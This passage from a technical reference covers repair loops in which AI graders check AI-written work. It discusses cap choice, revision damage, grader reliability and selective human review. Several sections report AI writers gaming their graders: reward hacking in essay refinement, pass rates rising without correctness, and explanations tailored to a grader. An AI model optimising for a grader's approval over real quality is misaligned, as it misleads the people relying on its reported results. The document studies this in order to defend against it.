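The formulas treat attempts as independent, but a repair loop tells the writer what was wrong. If the feedback helps, *q* rises from round to round, and late passes are more likely to be good than the formulas predict. In a study of people solving programming problems with AI, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), 44 of the 73 sessions that failed at the first attempt succeeded later, half of them by about the third turn. Later attempts can therefore be good, but the study doesn't show that feedback was the reason, because fresh attempts would probably have solved some of the problems too. Feedback can also teach the writer to satisfy the grader without fixing the work, which raises *b*. A writer that misunderstood the task may repeat its mistake in every version, so that *q* is lower after a rejection than before it.

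The error rates also vary with the writer. Iyengar found that HumanEval's basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and found it was higher for weaker models. Both findings can hold. Suppose one writer is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, while another is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs. If the tests accept all good programs, 3% of the first writer's passes are wrong, compared with 12% of the second's. A stronger writer can therefore make passes more reliable even though its mistakes are harder to catch.

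Grading can also be stricter on hard tasks than on easy ones, as Iyengar found with an AI grader of software fixes. Using one average *b* for such a batch would overstate the number of false passes on hard tasks and make late passes look worse than they are.

Finally, the formulas assume that each grading is independent of the others. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) states this assumption and sends every check to the grader in a new context window to justify it. This removes the memory of earlier verdicts, but the same model may still misread the same passage in the same way, and the SWE Atlas grader almost never changed its verdict between runs.

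This matters most for the task that the writer can't do. If the writer keeps submitting nearly the same bad workbook and the grader keeps giving the same verdict, the chance of a false pass stays near 10% whatever the cap. It reaches 88% within 20 gradings only if the grader has an independent chance of error on each version. A real loop could fall anywhere between these figures, or above them if the writer learns what the grader overlooks. To find out, a developer can have people judge samples of the work that passed on the first grading, the second, and so on, and see how quickly the share of good work falls.

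## What repair rounds do to quality, and how to choose the cap

Anthropic's own figures support using repair rounds. When Outcomes entered public beta, the company reported that agents using it had success rates up to 10 points higher than agents in a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. In Anthropic's internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint slides.

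Anthropic doesn't disclose the number of tasks, the success rates before and after, who or what judged success, or how many repair rounds the writer used. It also doesn't say whether 8.4% means percentage points or a relative increase. If half the documents were good before, the new rate would be 58.4% in the first case and 54.2% in the second. If the loop's own grader scored the results, some of the gain would be automatic, because the writer had revised its work to satisfy that grader. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, attributes a gain of up to 10 points to Managed Agents as a whole, which also includes tools and error recovery, so the grader may account for only part of that gain.

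### Repair with and without specific feedback

Outside researchers have published much more detail. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a rubric of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. GPT-4.1 graded every answer. The models then had four chances to revise, either with feedback on the criteria they had failed or with only a general request to improve. These are some of the pass rates, in percent:

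| Writer | Feedback | First answer | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 3 repairs | 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Specific | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Specific | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 | Specific | 27.5 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
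| GPT-5 | None | 27.5 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Specific | 1.4 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Without specific feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points, and many scored lower. With specific feedback, the three stronger models in the table made 72% to 79% of their total gain in the first repair and at least 90% in the first two. A cap of three gradings would have kept most of the benefit.

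Repairs also became less effective with each round. Claude's first repair cut the number of failing answers by 77%, the second cut what was left by 69%, the third by 51% and the fourth by 43%. The problems that remain after each round are presumably the harder ones.

Much of the first repair's gain came from seeing the requirements. In another test, Lee and colleagues showed the writer the whole rubric without marking which criteria it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose to 70.7% after one repair, compared with 76.4% with specific feedback. The grader's verdicts mattered more in later rounds. After four repairs, Gemini passed 94.7% of the time with specific feedback and 75.8% with only the rubric. A developer can get some of the first repair's gain by giving the writer the rubric before the first draft. Nowicki and Bhat agree that this helps the writer, though not enough to replace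 a separate grader.

This makes Anthropic's figures even harder to interpret. If the writer in the standard prompting loop never saw the rubric, some of the 10 points may have come from seeing the rubric rather than from the grading.

When Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half the criteria, models fixed the faults the feedback identified but had trouble fixing the rest. So if a grader misses a fault, the writer will probably leave it while repairing the others.

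The pass rates in the table probably overstate the improvement in quality. GPT-4.1 both supplied the feedback and scored the result, and the study's human experts checked the criteria, not the revised answers. Models also drafted most of the rubrics from official answers, so a failed criterion could reveal part of the solution, whereas a rubric for a Costco valuation reveals much less.

The best number of repairs also depends on the task. In *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), an AI grader reviewed replies in mental-health conversations, and the writer could revise up to four times. Most of the improvement came from the first revision, and later revisions brought no statistically significant gain. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) reports that long surveys of computer science research scored best on automatic measures after the third revision. Long documents have more room for faults, so they may need more rounds,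 but each round also costs more.

### When revision damages good work

A revision can break something that was right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, had 29 openly available models revise their answers once, with no new information, and counted both the corrections and the damage:

> change in accuracy = share wrong at first × recovery rate − share right at first × harm rate

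The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But it started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones, so it spoiled 159 and corrected 122. Setting the change to zero gives the point at which revision stops helping:

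> break-even share of right answers = recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate)

For Llama, this is about 87%, and 89% of its first answers were right.

A grader reduces this risk by sending back only the work it rejects. On the easy tasks in the earlier mixed batch, 80% of first drafts were good, but only 18% of the rejected drafts were. Zhang tested a similar arrangement, using a statistical model to choose which first answers to revise. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reading questions was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% when it revised selectively. But on a test of cause and effect, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. A lenient grader would miss useful repairs in the same way. Zhang treats the results on selection as exploratory.

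More repair rounds give a writer more chances to make the work worse. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which tested small coding models, one combination of models had to keep revising programs that already worked. It broke 6 more programs than it fixed in the first round, 7 more in the second and 22 more in the third. Leaving each program alone once it succeeded kept the gains and avoided the damage. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern over five rounds without outside feedback. Accuracy mostly levelled off after the first round, and in freely written answers, harmful changes came to outnumber helpful ones.

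Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested a newer model in a loop much closer to the ones in this reference. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted 748 pictures of tables into web pages. The same model graded each version from 0 to 100 and listed its errors, and the writer revised the table seven times. Kim then compared every version with a correct one that neither the writer nor the grader had seen:

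| After seven revisions | 476 financial tables | 272 tables from mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the first version | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Worse than the first version | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Much worse (included in the row above) | 11.8% | 4.4% |

On the financial tables, average similarity to the correct version fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and almost half of the drop came in the first revision. On the mixed documents, gains and losses cancelled out, so the average barely moved. A developer who looked only at that average would have missed the damaged tables.

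In a typical failure, the first version correctly put a section label in an ordinary cell. The grader called this an error, and the writer turned the label into a heading across the whole table. A rubric that stated the convention might have prevented this. But when Kim removed the grader's comments and just asked for improvements, the average loss on 99 financial tables stayed the same, so the comments weren't the only cause.

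It worked better to tell the writer to preserve the table's structure unless the picture clearly showed a mistake. Without grader feedback, this instruction reduced the number of badly damaged financial tables from 17 to 4. It did not raise average quality, and in a smaller test it did not reliably protect tables when the writer also received feedback. Kim's average loss did not recur in later runs, so its size is uncertain.

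Some evidence suggests that more rounds can keep helping. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) ran several chains of revisions on the same reasoning problems and took a majority vote among their answers. Although individual chains were erratic, the vote continued to correct mistakes over successive rounds and rarely spoiled a right answer. This works when answers are short enough to compare, but there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among outputs like five different Costco workbooks.

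### When the grader's score rises but quality does not

Developers often measure improvement with the same grader that requested the changes. *HLER* (2026) describes a system that writes economics papers and revises them in response to an AI reviewer. Over 12 runs, the average score rose from 4.8 out of 10 to 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 in the final drafts. Clarity gained 2.1 points and novelty only 0.3, which is plausible, since rewriting can make a paper clearer but rarely gives it a new idea. But the scores don't show whether an economist would find the papers better.

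*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human raters. A model revised each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. A second copy of the same model graded every version and suggested changes. The rubric had scales from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall score.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, and they varied whether the writer and the grader each saw one or three previous rounds. This made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. Three people rated each version with the same rubric. No rater saw two versions from the same series, so nobody could reward an essay for improving on the last draft.

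With GPT-3.5, the AI grader and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The grader's scores then rose and levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. On grammar and punctuation, however, both sets of scores kept improving. The human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or fell in later ones.

The gap between the loop's grader and the human scores appeared when the writer and grader saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when they shared three rounds than when they shared one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. A separate GPT-3.5 grader that saw only the current essay stayed close to the human scores. With GPT-4, the loop's grader was still too generous, but the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

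Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the writer and the grader to misread the rubric in the same way. The grader may also have rewarded the writer for following its advice. Both explanations support Anthropic's decision to start a new grader for every round. But a new copy of the same model still has that model's preferences, and the study never used different models for the two roles. The study was also small, and both models it used are now very old.

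Evidence from newer models comes from different tasks. In Kim's experiment, the grader often failed to distinguish better versions from worse ones. It gave the same score to two differing versions of a financial table 49% of the time, and picking the top-scoring version gave worse results on average than keeping the first. On the mixed documents, picking the top-scoring version achieved only 20% to 28% of the possible improvement.

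*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a clearer split between passing the grader and being correct, though the results come from training a model rather than repairing a single piece of work. The researchers rewarded Gemma 3 12B for mathematics answers that an AI grader accepted. Before training, the grader passed 65% of the model's answers, but only 24% were correct. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose to between 81% and 86%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24%. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly. When the grader first solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, its pass rate almost exactly matched the share of correct answers.

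Training changes the model, so it can exploit a grader's weaknesses more thoroughly than a few repair rounds can. The result still shows that a rising pass rate is not enough evidence of improvement, even with fairly recent models.

### A field account of loops with three attempts

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running repair loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. The loops revise the instructions for another AI agent. A writer proposes a change, and the software tests it if a grader approves. If the grader rejects a proposal, the writer gets up to three attempts and retains the earlier objections.

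That memory makes revision more efficient, but the writer also learns from it what this particular grader will accept. Wahi points out that a proposal accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better tailored to the grader. The cap limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

Over about 50 rounds, the loop's safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. The grader had approved six of these before tests showed that they made the agent worse. One of the six cut the agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. In another incident, the writer changed the agent's explanations to suit the grader. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

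The people who maintain a grader can make the same mistake. Wahi describes tuning a grader that rated code from 1 to 5. It matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set included those 15 and the grader still matched 12 of them, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

That drop may exaggerate the problem. People scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the rest, so some of the disagreements may be that model's mistakes. The drop is still a good reason to test a grader on work that wasn't used to tune it. In the same project, four rounds of rewriting the grader's instructions brought no improvement. Making the grader write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, though that is a difference of only five directories.

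Wahi's solution is to reject any change that fails a code check, even if the grader approves it. Changes that pass both the code checks and the grader still have to do well in tests. A second paper by Wahi, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), gives a useful warning sign, which is when the score the system optimizes goes up while an independent measure of quality goes down. A developer can see this only by collecting the independent measure.

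### Setting the cap from a checked sample

For most repair loops, the best independent measure is human judgement of a sample. The developer can run a trial batch with a cap a few gradings higher than seems necessary and save the artifact and the verdict every time. People then judge the work accepted at each grading, without knowing which round it came from. Another grading is worth allowing if:

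> value of the added good work > harm from the added bad work + cost of the extra round

In the earlier mixed batch of 1,000 tasks, the second grading added 104 good artifacts and 43 bad ones, while the third added 36 good and 35 bad. If a bad valuation does as much harm as a good one does good, the third grading is barely worthwhile even before counting its cost. If a bad one does twice as much harm, the cap should be 2, and if it does three times as much, the cap should be 1. That example assumed the writer learned nothing from feedback. The trial shows how much difference feedback makes on the developer's own tasks.

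Late passes are the hardest to measure because there are so few. With 100 tasks of the same mix, the first grading would accept about 46 artifacts and the fifth only about 4. People should therefore check every late pass in the trial. If there are still too few to judge, the developer should keep the cap low until there is more evidence.

People should also compare some artifacts before and after each repair, including ones that the grader rejected both times, to see how often a repair fixes a fault and how often it introduces one. This comparison matters most when the software returns the last version even if it never passed, as LangChain's does, because the user then gets any faults the final repair introduced. If the grader's scores keep rising after the human scores have stopped rising, the extra rounds are fitting the output to the grader without making it better.

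A developer with no trial data could start with three gradings, which allow two repairs. *RefineBench* supports this when feedback is specific and the writer is strong. *PAIR-SAFE* suggests that one repair is enough for short replies, while a long document with many separate faults may need three or four.

### Stopping early

Some runs should stop before they reach the cap. Nowicki and Bhat warn that if every run hits the cap with the same kind of fault, the writer can't act on the feedback and further rounds waste money. A developer can apply the same idea within a run by stopping it when a fault has returned twice after attempts to fix it.

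The rule should compare the reasons for failure as well as the names of the failed criteria. In the charging-station run, the criterion for the named operator failed first over a news article and then over a press release, so the writer was making progress. If the grader had objected to the same press release three times, another attempt would probably have been pointless.

A fault may keep returning because the writer lacks information it needs, two criteria contradict each other, or the grader is wrong. With Anthropic's Outcomes, a developer's program can read the grader's explanation after each grading and interrupt the run. It can also send the writer a message during the run, for instance to supply a missing figure.

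### Choosing the version to release

The last version isn't always the best. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that when a model kept revising without a check, its fifth answer was sometimes worse than its second. With a grader that stopped the process when quality fell, the answers won up to 72.5% of comparisons with the unchecked ones.

When the loop reaches its cap, it can return an earlier version. *Writer-R1* (2026) allows five gradings and returns the highest-scoring draft if none reaches the pass mark. But in Kim's results, the highest-scoring table was often worse than the first version, so this approach can return the wrong draft.

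A safer method is to discard any version that fails a code check, prefer the one that meets the most essential criteria, and choose the earlier version in a tie. On Kim's financial tables, choosing the latest of the tied versions lost about three times as much quality as choosing the earliest. Kim also tried replacing a version only when a later one scored clearly higher. Requiring a lead of 20 points out of 100 improved the mixed documents, but no required lead improved the financial tables. The software should keep the label showing that the work never passed, whichever version it returns.

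Work that passes should get a final check from a fresh grader. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends a last check in a new context window once the agent believes it has finished, so that the assumptions behind the work don't influence the verdict. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives similar advice for code review. Outcomes already uses a new context for every grading, but the writer has read all the grader's earlier explanations and may have adapted to the grading model's preferences.

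The final grader should therefore be one whose feedback the writer has never seen, preferably a model from another company. If this grader rejects the work, the developer shouldn't simply send its explanation to the writer and have the same grader check the revision, because the writer could then adapt to this grader too and the check would no longer be independent.

If the AI revises its output after the last grading, as it can in the closing turn in Outcomes, the grader hasn't checked the new version. The developer should release the graded version or have the new one graded separately, because even a small correction can damage something else, as the revised tables and programs show.

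### Reporting the number of attempts

A pass rate after repair means little without the number of attempts. In *RefineBench*, GPT-5 scored 27.5% on first answers and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 18.7%, but after four repairs with specific feedback, Claude scored 98.4% and GPT-5 scored 79.0%. A company could truthfully advertise either model as the better one by choosing which round to report. Llama 3.1 70B, a much weaker model, reached 69.7% after four repairs, far above GPT-5's 27.5% on first answers.

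A pass is also weaker evidence of quality when the cap allows more attempts, because each extra grading gives bad work another chance to pass. For the same tasks and grader, a 95% pass rate with a cap of 2 is better evidence than the same rate with a cap of 20.

A useful report gives the cap, the share of all tasks that passed at each grading, and the share that never passed. Leaving out tasks that reached the cap would make every loop look better than it is. The report should also state whether the writer saw the rubric and give human or test results separately from the loop's verdicts.

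The average number of repairs is a helpful addition but can't replace those figures. *Writer-R1* reports averages from 0.68 to 2.45 revisions for six writers, with a maximum of four. An average of 0.68 could mean that 68% of drafts needed one revision, or that 83% passed immediately and the other 17% used all four.

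## Deciding which verdicts a person should check

If an analyst rechecks every workbook that a repair loop passes, the loop saves much less time. *Selective grading* is a compromise: the AI grader decides the clear cases, and a person decides the doubtful ones. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes systems older than language-model graders that estimated their confidence in each exam mark and sent any mark below a threshold to a human marker, as Texas does with its state tests. Selective grading works only if the software can identify which verdicts are likely to be wrong.

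### Signals of doubt

The best-studied signal is disagreement between repeated gradings of the same work. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to measure it, including the share of votes for the most common grade and the gap between the two most common grades. On a scale with several levels, these two measures can give different pictures. If ten gradings split evenly between levels 3 and 4, each level has 50% of the votes and the gap is zero. If level 3 gets five votes and the rest are scattered across other levels, its share is still 50%, but it is clearly ahead. With yes-or-no verdicts, the two measures always rank cases in the same order, so a developer can just count votes.

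A grader can also state its confidence, for instance from 1 to 10. Another signal is the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" or "no" as it writes its verdict, though many commercial services don't reveal this. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared these signals on yes-or-no verdicts about students' science answers. Here are the averages for the four larger models, all openly available:

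| Signal | Gradings needed | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 63% | 0.14 |
| Agreement between gradings | 5 | 55% | 0.22 |
| Probability of "yes" or "no" | 1 | 64% | 0.24 |

The ranking column shows the chance that a right verdict has a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 50% is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

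Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend stated confidence because it has the smallest calibration error. But choosing which verdicts to review depends on ranking them by how likely they are to be right, and stated confidence and word probability did this about equally well, though neither did it very well. Calibration is also easier to fix. If verdicts with a stated confidence of 90% are right 75% of the time, the developer can treat them as 75% certain, but this doesn't help separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

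Agreement between gradings was the worst of the methods for ranking verdicts because all five votes matched 89.5% of the time, which left most comparisons tied. The graders were right only about 75% of the time, so even if every split vote had led to a wrong verdict, about one in six unanimous verdicts would still have been wrong. Even in the best runs, only 11% to 20% of verdicts could skip review if no more than 5% of those were to be wrong.

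A more accurate grader should do better, but repeated grading may then flag almost nothing. The SWE Atlas grader, for instance, changed its verdict between runs on only about four of 510 criteria.

Disagreement between models can reveal errors that one model makes every time, but not confident errors that the models share, which Rao and Callison-Burch found to be common. The decision models' confidence was more useful. On six of the seven graded-scale tests, verdicts given with lower confidence were more likely to be wrong. Passing these doubtful verdicts to another AI still improved accuracy only slightly. A person who knows the field might do better, but Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test that.

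Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* also lets the grader answer "cannot assess" instead of met or unmet. The developer chooses whether the software then skips the criterion, scores it as zero, gives partial credit or counts it as failed. Skipping may suit a benchmark, but in a repair loop it could let a workbook pass with an essential criterion unchecked. Counting it as failed may lead the writer to change something that isn't broken. The writer can supply a source the grader can't find, but a person should check the criterion if the grader can't read the file at all.

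"Cannot assess" indicates that evidence is missing, not that the grader has likely made a mistake. A grader that misreads a criterion will usually grade it instead of returning "cannot assess". It is unclear how reliably graders use this option when they should.

A pass that comes only after several repairs is another warning sign, because hard tasks make up a larger share of late passes than of early ones. Recording the number of repairs takes no extra effort. The evidence comes from arithmetic and from programs checked by tests, so a developer should confirm the pattern with an AI grader before relying on it.

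### What human review cost and bought in SURE

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested a full selective grading system called SURE on answers from 46 students to 130 questions in an introductory programming course for psychologists. Three small OpenAI models scored each answer 20 times, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The most common score became the grade, and the share of gradings that gave it became the certainty. If 13 of the 20 agreed, the certainty was 65%.

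The researchers used the first assignment to choose a threshold of 70%, then applied it to the other four. Answers below the threshold went to people. Four of the researchers had marked the answers independently, although one marked only two of the five assignments, and their most common score counted as correct. These are the estimated chances of a correct score on the last four assignments:

| Grader | Correct scores |
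|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano with human review | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano with human review | 87% |
| GPT-oss-20b with human review | 89% |
| All three models combined, with human review | 93% |
| Individual human graders | 91% to 95% |

The combined models matched a typical human grader's accuracy, but usually saved only 26% to 58% of the marking time. Single models often saved more, in some cases over 80%, partly because they gave many wrong scores with high certainty, so no person checked them. The abstract gives a saving of 40% to 90%, which a reader could easily mistake for the saving at human-level accuracy.

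Review made the biggest difference for the students whom the models had graded far too low. Without it, the combined models put at least one student's assignment grade 3.2 points (on a 10-point scale) below the human graders' range. With review, the largest gap was 0.4 points.

Korthals and colleagues later repeated the test with GPT-5, alone and combined with two weaker models. Each model graded every answer seven times:

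| Grader | Course grades within the human range | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no review | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with review | 87% | About 93% |
| Three models, no review | 24% | 100% |
| Three models with review | 96% | About 40% |

The paper suggests that weaker models can help uncover a strong model's confident errors. That may be true, but people also did about 60% of the original marking work with the three models, compared with 7% with GPT-5 alone. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same number of human hours.

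The accuracy gained from review is probably overstated too. The researchers replaced each flagged score with one a human grader had already given, rather than having someone regrade the answer, and they measured accuracy against those same human scores. The time savings also leave out the hours spent running the models.

### Errors that no signal flags

Some wrong verdicts look just as certain as right ones. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, a study from January 2026, had the openly available model Qwen 2.5 72B grade short science answers as correct or incorrect, ten times each. If too few of the ten gradings agreed, the answer went to a person. They report percentages, which come to this for 1,000 answers:

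| Agreement required | Graded automatically | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 982 | 222 |
| 95% | 856 | 162 |

The stricter rule sends another 126 answers to people, and about 60 of those, nearly half, had wrong verdicts. That is about twice the usual error rate, so disagreement predicts errors. But another 162 wrong verdicts still go unchecked. No stricter threshold could catch them, because 95% agreement among ten gradings already means that all ten agreed.

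Deng and colleagues got worse results when they used five categories instead of two. The strict rule left only 54% of answers to the grader, which still got 36% of them wrong.

A person should therefore also check a random sample of the passes that no signal flagged. As in the first validation, they should judge the work before seeing the grader's verdict.

An audit that finds no errors proves less than it may seem to. If a share *p* of passes is wrong, then:

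> chance of finding no errors in *n* random passes = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 3%, 100 audited passes will contain no error about 5% of the time. So a clean audit of 100 passes rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%. A handy approximation for the highest plausible rate is 3 ÷ *n*:

| Passes audited, all correct | True error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
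| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |

Suppose the loop passes 1,000 workbooks and analysts check all 150 that a signal flagged. They also audit 100 of the other 850 and find two bad ones. The best estimate is that 17 of the 850 are bad, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 60. The firm can narrow the interval by combining audits from several months, as long as the loop and the kind of work stay the same.

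### When the grader's own output is faulty

A verdict may also need attention if the grader's reply is malformed or quotes something that isn't in the work. *GradeAgentOps* (Anghel, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs such replies, tested on 1,000 university exam answers. The grader had to quote the student's answer for every rubric point it credited, and ordinary code checked the quotation and the format. If the check failed, a second model had a limited number of attempts to correct the grader's output. Unlike a repair round, this left the student's answer unchanged.

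Repair reduced the share of gradings with an invalid quotation from 5.7% to 2.5%, but it didn't bring the scores closer to the human grader's. Weighted kappa went from 0.628 to 0.624. A valid quotation makes a verdict easier to check, but the verdict can still be wrong. Agreement rose to 0.648 when the AI grader could also see how it had scored similar answers earlier. Two human graders had a weighted kappa of 0.678 with each other.

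When the attempts ran out, the system accepted the last usable grading and kept a flag on it. This happened in 2.5% of cases, the same share that still had invalid quotations. In a repair loop, a person should check any pass with such a flag. The developer should also set separate caps on repairs to the grader's output and repairs to the artifact. Otherwise, a missing bracket in the grader's reply could use up one of the writer's attempts.

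### How much to review

The right amount of review depends mainly on how much harm a false pass does. If a check would find the fault, it is worth making when:

> chance that the pass is wrong × harm from a false pass > cost of the check

If a check costs $30 and a bad workbook does $200 of damage, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 15%. In the mixed batch from the earlier cap example, about 12% of passes at the first grading were wrong, compared with 29% at the second. The firm would therefore check all passes from later gradings and release those from the first, except any it selects for audit or another signal flags. If a bad workbook does $1,000 of damage, the threshold falls to 3% and an analyst should check every pass, though the loop can still save time on the drafts.

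These chances have to come from work that people have checked. The grader's own confidence is not a usable substitute, since Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that 86% of the stated confidences and word probabilities were above 0.8. SURE's developers chose their threshold with the F1 score, which gives equal weight to an unnecessary check and a missed error. A firm that loses much more from a missed error than from an unnecessary check should set a higher threshold.

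*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that lets developers choose an acceptable error rate for automatic verdicts. The method uses human-labelled examples to find a threshold that should, with high confidence, keep the error rate below that level. If the grader is uncertain, it first searches the web for more evidence, and only the verdicts that remain uncertain go to a person. Guarantees of this kind depend on new work resembling the labelled examples.

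For some uses, the law may require more review than this calculation suggests. Korthals and colleagues argue that SURE fits the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of AI grading in education. But in SURE, nobody reads the answers that the models grade with high certainty. According to Nagl, German law requires examiners in professional exams to read every script themselves, so selective review would not be enough for those exams. Even full review may miss errors, and nobody has yet tested how well examiners of legal answers correct an AI's confident but wrong proposals.

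### When to validate again

The first validation applies only to the grader, rubric and kind of work that the developer tested. How much of it a developer has to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New grader model or prompt | Run the new grader on the stored work that people have already judged, then reset the review threshold |
| Edited criterion | Have people judge that criterion again under the new wording, then rerun the grader |
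| New kind of artifact, or a new writer | Collect a new sample and have people judge it |

The threshold needs resetting for each grader because a good value for one can be bad for another. SURE's 70% threshold suited the three models combined but was too low for each one alone.

A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so Nagl recommends specifying the exact version. Exam boards mix scripts with known scores into the normal pile to catch human markers who have become stricter or more lenient. A firm can do the same with a few workbooks in each batch.

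A small edit to a criterion can make error rates measured before it useless. In an earlier version of the programming course's rubric, students lost a point if they didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0. Korthals and colleagues changed the criterion to accept any mention of the idea, and the share of wrong scores on that question fell from 45% to 14%. They also switched to other models, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement.

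If many flagged verdicts concern the same criterion, the developer should check its wording before paying people to keep correcting the grader. If the wording changes partway through a batch, the workbooks already graded need regrading, or two identical workbooks could get different verdicts.
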